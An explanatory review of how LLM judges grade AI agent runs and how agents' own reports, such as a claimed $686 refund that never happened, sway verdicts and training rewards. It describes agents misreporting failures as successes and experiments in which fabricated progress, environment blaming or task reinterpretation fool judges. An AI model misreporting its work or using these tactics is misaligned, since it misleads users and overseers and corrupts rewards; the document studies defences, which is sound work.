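# Hiding, discounting or checking an AI agent's own report before its work is judged

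## What does a judge read, and where do the agent's own claims enter?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, for example to search a database, fill in a web form or send an email. It reads each result and chooses its next step. When it stops, it usually writes the user a short message about what it did. Someone then has to decide whether it did the task. For some tasks, a program can check this by comparing the result with a known correct one, but such checks take experts a long time to write and miss good solutions that nobody anticipated. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed the runs of web agents, and the official rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. Many developers therefore give the decision to a second language model, the judge.

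The judge reads some or all of the trajectory, which is the full record of a run: the request, the agent's text, its actions and what the tools returned. That record includes the agent's self-report, which is anything it writes about its own work. An agent that failed can still write that it succeeded, and a judge that accepts this claim will pass the run. If the verdict is then used as a reward in training, the agent is rewarded for the false claim. Developers have tried hiding the self-report from the judge, telling the judge to give it less weight, and checking it against evidence that the agent did not write.

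### A refund that never happened

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it. Advani studied runs from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The rules of the original version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), show how such a run can unfold.

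The airline agent serves 500 customers with 2,000 reservations. It cannot open the database directly, but it has thirteen tools, six of which can change a record. It also has a policy document that sets out when a customer may cancel and where the refund goes. The cancellation tool does not enforce this policy, so the agent has to check it. Another language model plays the customer.

In a run with a phantom refund, a customer might ask to cancel a flight and get the money back. The agent calls a lookup tool, receives the reservation and reasons that the customer qualifies. It then never calls the cancellation tool, or calls it and gets an error, but still confidently tells the customer that the refund is on its way. The customer sees the conversation but not the tool calls, so they can't tell this run from one in which the money is coming. When the conversation ends, a program compares the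 database with the correct final version, finds a difference and scores the run zero.

Four kinds of material remain from that run, and they differ in who writes them.

The **reasoning text** is what the agent writes between actions to explain or plan its steps. Nothing in the airline's systems constrains what the agent writes there. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) represents each step of a trajectory as an observation, a piece of reasoning and an action. Someone can rewrite all the reasoning without changing the observations or actions.

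The **closing message** is the last text the agent sends to the user. The agent has the same freedom here, but the message can also be part of the work. Yao and colleagues give one score of 0 or 1 for whether the final database matches the target and another for whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for, then multiply the two. In one of their retail tasks, the customer wants to know how much money two options would save, and the agent fails unless it states both amounts, which a judge cannot check without reading the agent's messages.

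The **execution log** is the machine-made record of tool calls and their results. The agent chooses which calls to make and what to put in them, but the tools write the results. In a case from *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent trajectories with built-in risks, a mail tool returned the status "failed" because the server had timed out, but the agent told the user that the email had gone to all participants, which anyone reading the log could see was false.

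The **environment state** consists of the files, databases and applications as they stand when the run ends. The agent can change this state only by acting. The state sometimes contains evidence that the log lacks. *Experience Rot* (2026) covers agents that learned to use a service before an update changed it. In one case, the calendar tool's new definition used "guests", but the agent still wrote "attendees". The service accepted such outdated calls. An agent told its user that the event included Paul and Maya, although the stored event had no participants. The log of such a run contains an accepted call and no error.

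But a database record may contain the agent's own claim. In AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated personal apps, the agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a supervisor's database. Advani treats that field as a claim. Two of the four agent designs in the data never wrote "fail", whatever the outcome.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning scores a model's repeated attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a customer-support agent at a fictional seller of computer parts. The agent attempted each of 1,000 training tasks 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the company's systems. A judge graded the agent's final response against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the reward was the share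 of criteria the response met. After one pass through the tasks, the agent's pass rate on 150 unseen tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

Their rubrics contain checkable facts, for instance that the response should identify a power supply as too weak for a graphics card. Grading the response is reasonable for a criterion like that, because the response is the work. For a criterion such as "the agent issued the refund", the response would only be the agent's claim that it did so.

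Mehta and colleagues turned rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training agents. It compares each run with the other runs on the same task. In the version that Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set out, run *i* with reward Rᵢ gets an "advantage" of

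Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of all runs in the group).

A positive advantage makes the run's text more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another common version of the advantage, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose eight runs attempt the airline refund. Two succeed and six fail, but in two of the failed runs the agent claims that the money is on its way. If the judge scores all eight correctly, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If the judge accepts the two false claims, the average rises to 0.5. The two runs with false claims then get an advantage of +0.5, the same as the real successes, and the penalty for the four runs in which the agent admitted failure doubles from −0.25 to −0.5.

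The update applies a run's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote, but not to the tools' output. The sentence about the refund therefore gets the same advantage as the database lookup before it. A simpler method is to keep the runs that the judge passes, including any false successes it misses, and train the model to imitate them.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

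The refund run is a *false success*, meaning a failed run in which the agent says it completed the task. An *honest failure* is a failed run in which the agent says it did not complete the task. Neither term implies anything about intent, since an agent may have misread a tool's output.

Advani sorted failed τ²-bench runs by the wording of the closing message. A message counted as a false success if it contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been", or a refund with an amount. It counted as an honest failure if it contained phrases such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human agent. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous. The rule is a little crude because it treats "Shall I proceed?" as an honest failure, although an agent that asks this has stopped halfway and admitted nothing. Still, human labels agreed with the rule on 91.5% of a 200-run sample. By this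 rule, 45% of the failed airline runs were false successes.

The measures of a judge's accuracy are easiest to see with invented numbers. Take 100 runs, with no ambiguous ones:

| What happened | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| False success | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest failure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| All runs | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of failed runs that the judge passes. Here 40 runs failed and the judge passed 14 of them, so the rate is 35%. The judge passed 60% of the false successes but 10% of the honest failures, so a different mix of the two would give the same judge a different rate.

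*Recall* is the share of a given kind of case that the judge finds, so a recall figure means little unless the kind is stated. This judge's recall is 90% for true successes (54 of 60), 65% for failures (26 of 40) and 40% for false successes (8 of 20). Its overall accuracy is 80%, even though it misses most of the false successes.

Some judges return a score as well as a verdict. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates two classes. It is the chance that a random case from one class gets a higher score than a random case from the other. Suppose a judge gives three false successes suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and two true successes 0.3 and 0.1. The false success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score ranks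 cases the wrong way round. Advani computes the AUROC both for false successes against true successes and for false successes against honest failures, and a judge can perform very differently on the two.

### What three web judges read

For an agent that works in a browser, the log consists of its clicks and keystrokes, and screenshots record what came back. Developers of judges have made different choices about which of this to include. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compare their own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two earlier ones:

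| Judge | Agent's final answer | Action history | Screenshots | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Yes | No | All, or the most recent if there are too many | No |
| WebJudge | No | Yes | Those most relevant to the task | No |
| Universal Verifier | Yes | Yes | Those most relevant to each criterion | Yes |

WebVoyager's judge is the most exposed to the agent's claims. Its prompt, in *WebVoyager* (2024), warns that the agent's response may not match the screenshots and tells the judge to trust the screenshots where the two conflict. But if the response mentions something that the screenshots do not show, the judge is to "choose to believe the content". If the airline refund were handled on a website and the agent falsely reported that it had been issued, there might well be no screenshot to contradict the report, and the judge would be instructed to believe it.

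WebJudge, by contrast, reads neither the agent's final response nor its intermediate reasoning. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) explains that some agents return no final response, and that the responses agents did return often contained fabrications that misled the judge. But when the user wants an answer, a judge that doesn't read the final response can't catch an agent's failure to give one. One of the annotators who worked with Rosset and colleagues recalled an agent that found the right transit page and extracted the names of the neighbourhood maps, but never gave the user the list.

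The Universal Verifier reads the final answer but ranks it below the screenshots as evidence. It writes its rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run. It then scores each criterion twice, once from a text record of the agent's actions and once with the screenshots, and treats a gap between the two scores as a possible fabrication. Rosset and colleagues also ran all three judges on the same language model, GPT-5.2. The judges still differ in their instructions, their choice of screenshots, their use of a rubric and whether they read the final answer. A difference in their accuracy therefore cannot by itself show how much reading the final answer lowers accuracy.

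### Ways to keep a claim from deciding the verdict

*Redaction* removes some or all of the agent's self-report from what the judge reads. Advani tried a mild form that cuts only the closing message, and a stricter one that cuts all of the agent's prose and leaves the user's requests, the tool calls and their results.

*Discounting* leaves the self-report in place but gives it less weight than other evidence. Usually this takes only an extra instruction to the judge, such as the warning in *Gaming the Judge* not to trust the agent's reasoning.

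A developer can also *require cited evidence*, so that the judge must point to a specific tool output or state reading for each verdict. In the refund case, the judge would have to cite a tool result confirming the refund, and there is none.

*Checking claims against the log* starts from the agent's report. The checker takes each statement, such as "I processed your refund", and looks in the log for a matching call and a result that confirms it.

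*Checking against the state* means opening the database and looking for the refund. In *OpenApps* (2025), a simulator for testing agents on everyday apps, a program gives a reward of 1 only if the complete state of the apps equals the target. Where no exact target exists, a judge can investigate for itself. One such judge, in *SCOUT* (2026), is prompted to rely on evidence it gathered and to pass the run if the final state meets the requirement, regardless of how that state came about.

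## How far can an agent's words alone change the verdict?

Hiding a self-report, or telling the judge to discount it, is worthwhile only if the report changes verdicts. Comparing runs that sound confident with runs that don't can't show whether it does, because the agents also acted differently. *Gaming the Judge* avoids this problem by changing only the reasoning text in each run.

### Rewriting the reasoning and nothing else

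The experiment used 800 runs on 659 web tasks, such as finding a hotel or filling in a form. AgentRewardBench supplied 300 of the runs, and the researchers collected the other 500 with two open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote new reasoning for failed runs, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. At each step it could draw only on that step and earlier ones, so the new reasoning could not be based on how the run ended. Nine models then judged the runs from the task, actions, reasoning and screenshots.

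The rewriter followed one of five strategies. Two changed only the style. *Competence boosting* made the agent sound sure of itself, and *reflective reasoning* made it sound slow and careful. The instructions for both forbade the rewriter to add any new claim about the page. The other three changed the content. *Progress fabrication* described steps that never happened, such as a filter taking effect. *Environment blaming* invented faults in the website to excuse the agent's behaviour. *Task reinterpretation* quietly restated the request so that whatever the agent had done seemed to satisfy it.

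One user wanted a package at a hot spring resort in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, with breakfast and dinner, but the agent clicked on March 31. In its original reasoning, the agent wrote only that it needed to select March 30. This was replaced with a fabricated claim that it had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the original run a failure because of the wrong date, but judged the rewritten run a success, although the list of actions still included the click on March 31.

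Two measures capture how often this happens. The *flip rate* is

P(judge passes the rewritten run | judge failed the original run),

and the change in the false positive rate (FPR) is

ΔFPR = FPR(rewritten runs) − FPR(original runs).

Dividing ΔFPR by the original rate gives the relative change. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 90%, is a relative one.

GPT-4o's results show how the measures fit together. It passed 29.2% of the failed runs with their original reasoning and about 56% with fabricated progress, a rise of 27.3 points. Its flip rate was 41.8%. That rate applies to the 70.8% of failed runs it had first judged correctly, so it accounts for 29.6 points. About 2% of the failed runs must therefore have changed from pass to fail.

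### Which judges gave way, and to what

Fabricated progress did the most damage, and its effect varied a lot between judges. The F1 score in this table combines precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded, with recall of true successes:

| Judge | F1, original reasoning | False positive rate, original reasoning | Increase with fabricated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29.2% | 27 points |
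| GLM-4.1V | 0.86 | 30.6% | 20 to 30 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 15.6% | about 7.5 points |
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6.4% | about 7.5 points |

A developer choosing among these four by F1 would see almost no difference. GPT-4o gave many false passes, but made up for them by recognising 92% of the true successes, compared with only 80% for o4-mini. The increase in o4-mini's false positive rate was small in absolute terms, at 7.5 points, but it more than doubled the rate.

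Assuming the rewriter obeyed the ban on new claims, changes of style alone raised false positive rates by 5 to 10 points, with the careful-sounding rewrites having relatively little effect. So the judges were more vulnerable to false statements of fact than to tone. This is somewhat encouraging for designing countermeasures, because a checker can compare a claim like "the filter is active" with a log but can't check a confident tone that way.

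The style rewrites alone could still change a verdict. One user asked for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay in 2021. The agent found a $1.08 billion sale, realised the building was an office complex, and ended by asking whether to keep looking. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to sound competent, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the run a success, even though the user still had no apartment price.

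Judges may rely on the text partly because they read screenshots badly, but most of the effect remained when the researchers replaced each screenshot with a written caption and ran GPT-4o again. Fabricated progress then raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points instead of 27.3, and the flip rate fell from 41.8% to 32.7%. Better vision also wouldn't fix a bias that Zou, Sridhar and colleagues found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. Judges often favour the more informative answer to a question about an image, even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image.

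Some of the labels in the rewriting experiment are less reliable than its design. GPT-5 labeled the 500 new runs as successes or failures. It matched a human annotator on all 50 sampled runs, but two other models' scores on that sample imply that one of the two outcomes occurred only two or four times. Labeling errors would affect the baseline rates more than the changes, because each run kept its label when its reasoning was rewritten.

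The two versions of each run differed only in wording, so the wording changed the verdicts. The experiment rewrote the agent's step-by-step reasoning but left its final answer to the user alone. The reasoning beside that answer was also rewritten, and in the Beppu run it was changed to say that the agent had found the exact package requested. Because a capable model was instructed to make the rewrites misleading, the results measure how far words can move a judge, and ordinary agents may move it less. The same paper found that judges missed more true successes when the reasoning was hidden, and that warnings and extra judging time reduced the effect of the wording but did not remove it.

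### An agent with instructions to sound confident

In a smaller test from the same paper, agents wrote the misleading text themselves. Two agents, both running on GPT-5 mini, attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to use confident, expert language and present anything unexpected as a minor issue. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but both judges overestimated the confident agent's rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9.

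The wording may not explain all of that gap, since both judges pass about 30% of failed runs even when nobody has tampered with the reasoning. An instruction about style can also change what an agent does next, which is why the researchers then ran the rewriting experiment. The sample of 50 tasks is also small. Still, the test shows that a short passage in an agent's instructions can make a judge badly overrate the agent, even when no second model edits the record afterwards.

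### Misleading reasoning in ordinary runs

Lù and colleagues examined the mistakes a GPT-4o judge made on agent runs in AgentRewardBench, where nobody had asked the agents to impress a judge. They found several kinds of mistake, two of which began with something false in the agent's reasoning.

In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it was in the second row and second column. The judge, which had no screenshot, repeated the mistake and passed the run. In another case, the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, though no filter was active, and the judge stated in its reasoning that the agent had applied the filter. The first agent had probably misread the page, but a judge that trusts the text makes the same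 error whether the agent is confused or deceptive.

Other mistakes had little to do with the agent's claims. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and truthfully reported that it had found the cereal, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Hiding the agent's message might not have prevented this error, because the agent never claimed to have bought anything.

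None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested reached 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures. Their error analysis describes types of mistake but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how many of these false passes came from the agent's words. The GPT-4o judge also had little to check those words against, because it read the reasoning and actions from the whole run but saw only the final page, as a screenshot or as text.

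Advani found that judges of customer-service runs gave clearly higher failure scores to runs that admitted failure than to runs that claimed success, whatever the actual outcome. Unlike the rewriting experiment, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the words, because it compares different runs.

### Do coding verifiers read the code?

A coding agent produces a patch, a set of changes to the program, that a judge can inspect directly, so the agent's commentary might matter less here. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues on which hidden tests decide whether a patch works.

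Their agent attempted each issue 26 times. A verifier, which is a judge trained for this purpose, then had to pick the best attempt. Jain and colleagues built it by training a 14-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect runs to answer YES or NO to the question of whether a run was correct. The score was

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)),

where the probabilities come from the model's own prediction of its next token. The attempt with the highest score won. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of the issues, so a perfect verifier would have reached that figure. A single attempt by the agent solved 34.4%.

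Jain and colleagues retrained the verifier with parts of its input missing to see what it relied on. With the patch and the full trajectory, its picks solved 42.8% of the issues. With the patch alone, they solved 37.6%, not much better than a single attempt. A third version, apparently trained on the trajectory without the agent's thoughts, reached 41.4%.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relied more on features such as the agent's thoughts than on the final patch, which alone determines whether the issue is fixed. Their numbers support this only in part. In the third version's figures, removing the thoughts lowered performance by 1.4 points, while removing everything except the patch lowered it by 5.2. Most of the trajectory's benefit would then come from the agent's commands and their output, which include test results and are good evidence. But the verifier's accuracy on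 single runs fell from 71.8% to 68.8% without the thoughts and to 68.0% with the patch alone, so on this measure the thoughts account for most of the drop. The verifier did worse without the thoughts on both measures, so they contained useful information as well as misleading claims.

An agent's own claims may have misled the verifier in one failed run that it accepted. Jain and colleagues looked for the passages that received the most attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) when the verifier answered YES, and the top two were both self-reports. One was a list of achievements just before the agent submitted its work, including that it had reproduced the issue and handled edge cases. The other began "Great! The fix works." This is a single example, and attention weights are weak evidence of what caused an answer, but one would expect this kind of text to mislead a verifier.

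### Newer judges

The judges in these experiments are now old, and stronger models may be harder to fool. For factual questions, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning behind them, while stronger judges were more selective and sometimes became more accurate. But even state-of-the-art judges can still be too lenient in general. *OSReward* (2026) compared their verdicts on computer-use runs with human verdicts and found that they shared a bias towards passing failed runs.

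The most careful test of a self-report on recent judges found no effect. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, took patches that 21 coding agents had written for 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and showed each patch to a judge in three ways: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message that the same agent had written about a different issue. The third version was a placebo, to separate the content of the message from the mere presence of extra text. About 820 of the patches were failures. On these, adding the agent's own message to the patch changed the false positive rate as follows:

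| Judge | Change in false positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

Li had predicted an increase. The intervals allow for small effects but rule out an average effect close to the 27 points that fabricated progress added for GPT-4o. The placebo made no detectable difference either.

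These judges still missed many failures. In Li's main experiment, where the judges saw only the issue and the patch, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini passed about 66% of the typical agent's failed patches and GPT-6 Sol passed 40%. On the same issues, the judges passed failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. The judges had not read the agents' prose, so the code itself must have looked convincing, and removing self-reports can't fix that.

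Li's study and *Gaming the Judge* differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to a single cause. Li's judges were newer, and the agents wrote their messages at the end of the run as part of their normal work, without being told to deceive. Li's judges could also read the patch directly, whereas a web judge has to piece together what happened from dozens of screenshots. My best guess is that several of these factors contributed, but only a test that varied them one at a time could separate their effects.

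In Li's control, the judges scored the same patch twice with no message either time, and their two verdicts agreed in only 88.5% to 92.4% of cases. A flip rate counts these random reversals as effects of the wording. They mostly cancel out in the change in false positive rate, which makes it the safer measure.

In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), one false sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge could check the evidence itself. The four judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, had the full trajectory and could run code, query databases and open files. The sentence, added to the judge's instructions, claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and determined with confidence that it failed, or that it succeeded, whichever contradicted the judge's usual verdict. To rule out random reversals, the researchers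 compared the majority of three verdicts with the sentence to the majority of three without it.

The judges often had the right evidence. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as requested, then deferred to the expert and failed the run. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then dropped it. Open-weight judges more often stopped looking too early or made up evidence.

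An agent's self-report is a weaker influence than this in at least two ways. It doesn't come from an outside expert, and it sits in the record under review, not in the judge's instructions. When Brown and colleagues placed their sentence in the middle of the trajectory, as if it were one of the agent's own turns, it had roughly half the effect. False claims of success also overturned fewer correct verdicts than false claims of failure on four of the five sets of tasks. On the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, false claims of success overturned more. Brown and colleagues suspect this is partly because the coding agents had left passing tests in the record, which may be harder for a false claim of failure to override than weaker evidence.

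## Does removing the agent's closing message make the judge more accurate?

If an agent's words can change a verdict, the simplest remedy is to hide them from the judge. Advani tried this with five judges on customer-service runs. Hiding the closing message raised four judges' scores a little and lowered the fifth's, and all five remained poor at telling false successes from true ones. Cutting text also removes useful information. Judges use an agent's reasoning to follow its actions, and in some tasks the closing message is what the user asked for.

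### Where claims survive a cut

A developer can cut more or less of the agent's text, and even the deepest cut leaves places where the agent's claims can still reach the judge:

| What the developer removes | What the judge still reads | A claim that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The closing message | Everything before it | "I've issued your refund", written two turns earlier |
| All of the agent's prose | The user's messages, tool calls and results | "Refund issued", typed into a tool call |
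| The agent's prose and its tool calls | The user's request and tool outputs | A file the agent wrote, which a tool later reads back |

In a conversation, the agent may announce a refund, receive the customer's thanks and then say goodbye. Removing only the closing message then leaves the announcement in place. Removing all the agent's prose deletes the announcement but leaves the thanks, which can still suggest that the refund was made even if the customer was only taking the agent's word for it.

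Tools can also make an agent's own claim look like independent evidence. For example, an agent that types "refund issued" into a support ticket and later opens the ticket gets its own words back as a tool result. Other such claims include the status that AppWorld agents write to the supervisor's database and progress reports saved as files.

Sometimes the claim comes from another model. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) studied agents that generate video clips, and showed a judge the frames of each clip together with the agent's log. When the log held only the agent's plan and a note that the video generator had finished, a judge with 32 billion parameters passed 25% of the failed clips. Xu then added a line that looked like a tool result but gave the verdict of a smaller, weaker model that had checked the clip. This verdict was often wrong, and with it in the log, the judge passed 69% of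 the failed clips.

### Almost ten thousand customer-service runs

Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. Eight models had produced them in three kinds of customer service, and 1,730 of the runs failed. The percentages in this table are shares of the failures:

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
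| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

There were 616 false successes in total, only 15 of them in telecom. The telecom customers can operate and check their own devices, so if an agent wrongly claims to have fixed a phone, the customer may tell it straight away. Advani suggests that this independent check keeps false successes down, but warns that one domain isn't enough to separate its effect from other differences.

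The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its false successes, the Qwen model's reasoning tended to explain why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani describes a false success as a claim that the tool history contradicts, but the labelling rule requires only a score of zero and a confident closing message, with no check against the tool history. Suppose the airline's policy forbids a cancellation, but the agent cancels the flight anyway and confidently reports doing so. The run scores zero, so it counts as a false success even though the report is true. Hiding that report can't help the judge, because the log confirms it. Advani does not count how many of the 616 runs are like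 this.

### Small changes in weak scores

The judges read a sample of about 95 false successes, 105 true successes and 105 honest failures. For each run, a judge answered whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani combined the answer and the confidence into a failure score. An answer of "not completed" with confidence 0.8 scored 0.8, and "completed" with the same confidence scored 0.2.

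This table shows how well the failure scores separated false successes from true ones, measured by AUROC:

| Judge | Full transcript | No closing message | No agent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Sonnet's 0.640 without the closing message was the best result in the study. Advani also tried a checklist of completion criteria and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, but no judge scored above 0.59 with either. Removing more than the closing message did no better than removing it alone, and four of the five judges scored slightly lower when more was removed.

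With samples this small, chance alone can produce differences of several hundredths. For n₁ runs of one class and n₂ of the other, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is approximately

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)),

which comes to 0.041 for 95 false and 105 true successes. A 95% interval therefore extends about 0.08 in each direction. Sonnet's scores of 0.640 and 0.605 are clearly better than guessing. Its 0.576 on the full transcript just misses, and no other score in the table can be told apart from 0.5.

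Comparing two columns is a little different, because the judge scored the same runs both times and some of the error cancels out. If r is the correlation between the errors of the two scores, the standard error of the difference is about

0.04 × √(2(1 − r)).

The standard error of the difference is 0.057 if the correlation between the two scores, r, is zero, and 0.04 if r is 0.5. Sonnet's gain of 0.064 would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only if r were at least two-thirds, and o3-mini's gain of 0.076 only if r were just over a half. Correlations that high are possible, but even then, one or two apparent gains among five judges would not be very surprising. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 0.022 is well within the range expected by chance.

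So the table does not establish that removing the closing message helped any judge, but it does not rule out a useful gain either. With r at 0.5, the interval for Sonnet's gain runs from slightly below zero to about 0.14. It is much more certain that the judges are weak overall, since even the top of the interval around Sonnet's best score is only about 0.72.

Li's experiment on code patches, which used newer judges and many more runs, also found no detectable benefit from withholding the closing message.

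### Why hiding confident words does so little

An agent that has issued a refund tells the customer in confident words, just as an agent that falsely claims a refund does. If those words make a judge more lenient, removing them makes the judge stricter with both true and false claims of success.

As a made-up example, suppose that from the log alone a judge gives two false successes failure scores of 0.7 and 0.5, and two true successes 0.4 and 0.2. If confident closing messages lower every score by 0.2, the false successes get 0.5 and 0.3 and the true ones get 0.2 and 0. Every false success still scores higher than every true one, so the AUROC is 1 with or without the messages, and deleting them gives the judge no new information about which successes are false.

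Hiding the messages can still change the verdicts. If the judge fails every run that scores above 0.45, it catches both false successes when it can't see the messages but only one when it can. Advani reports how well the judges ranked the runs, not how many failed runs they passed, so redaction may have reduced false passes without affecting the results in the table. But in this simple example, the developer could get the same reduction by leaving the messages in and failing every run that scores above 0.25.

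Missing information does not fully explain the judges' poor ranking either. Advani gave three of them the benchmark's own task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, which a careful reader could compare with the tool calls one by one. With this, Sonnet scored 0.632, GPT-4o 0.529 and Llama 0.528. Length may have been an obstacle. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters for a separate set of text classifiers and does not say whether the judges read more than that.

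Judges of such conversations also make mistakes that redacting the agent's claims would not fix. Li had judges compare two agents on the original τ-bench, where one agent's true score was nine points higher. One judge ranked the better agent lower because of a habit in how that agent followed procedure, which the benchmark's score ignores.

### Honest failures still look worse

Advani also compared the failure scores of false successes with those of honest failures. Both kinds of run failed, so an ideal judge would fail them all with similar confidence, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations of judge and prompt. This means that when a false success was paired with an honest failure, the false success got the higher failure score less than a third of the time.

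Advani attributes the pattern to the confident language of the closing message. But the pattern also held in those of the 25 combinations where the judge read no closing message or none of the agent's prose, so something in the rest of the record must contribute. An honest failure may contain a transfer to a human agent or a series of errors, while a false success may contain a call that went through but changed the wrong thing. The customer's replies could also reveal the outcome. If a judge's scores serve as rewards, redaction alone would therefore still give agents a higher reward for a false success than for an honest failure.

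The AppWorld runs seem to be a clean test because their agents write no closing message to a customer. In the failed runs where the agent recorded a status, it claimed success 1,425 times and admitted failure 454 times. Three judges read 100 runs of each kind, seeing only the agent's calls, such as a request for the contents of a shopping cart, and not the results. The best AUROC was 0.537, which Advani takes as evidence that judges fail even without prose to mislead them.

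That conclusion is too strong. The sample contained no successful runs, so the correct answer was "not completed" every time, and a perfect judge could easily have scored 0.5. The judges also couldn't see whether a call had worked. Sonnet's results are more informative. Its AUROC was 0.368 with the calls alone and 0.274 when it was also given the task and a hint that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change. It rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures, although it had read nothing that the agents wrote about their work. Advani suspects that judges treat a long list of calls as a sign of completion. On the easiest tasks, however, the false successes were shorter, averaging 23 calls against 37 for the honest failures.

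A small rewriting test shows that the closing message can change a judge's verdict. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to confidently claim success, and left the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs, or 24%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 39%. Hiding the message would have prevented these reversals. Redaction may therefore help more with an agent that has learned to describe its failures as successes than it did on the leaderboard runs.

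### Simple text classifiers find more

The transcripts contain signs of false success that the judges missed. Advani trained two small classifiers on labelled runs to tell false successes from true ones. They count words and word pairs, give rarer ones more weight, and learn which counts go with each class. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.849, far above Sonnet's 0.640. A much larger classifier, a fine-tuned language model with 184 million parameters, scored about the same, at 0.827. The small classifier that scored 0.825 takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge takes roughly four seconds.

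Advani also asked what share of false successes each method would find if a person could review only the most suspicious 10% of runs. A classifier found 72% of the false successes, and the best judge found 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs to review, not to decide outcomes on its own.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the judge, because the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them. Recalculating the judge's result for a sample with 7% false successes gives a recall of roughly 16%, so most of the gap remains.

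Other parts of the classifier's lead look less solid:

- The 72% probably comes from a test in which the same tasks appeared in the training data. The classifier's recall at the three published flag rates implies an AUROC of at least 0.91, well above what it reached on new tasks. A classifier that has seen a task before can learn that agents tend to fail it.
- Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones. A rule that flagged every airline and retail run and no telecom run would already have an AUROC of about 0.71.
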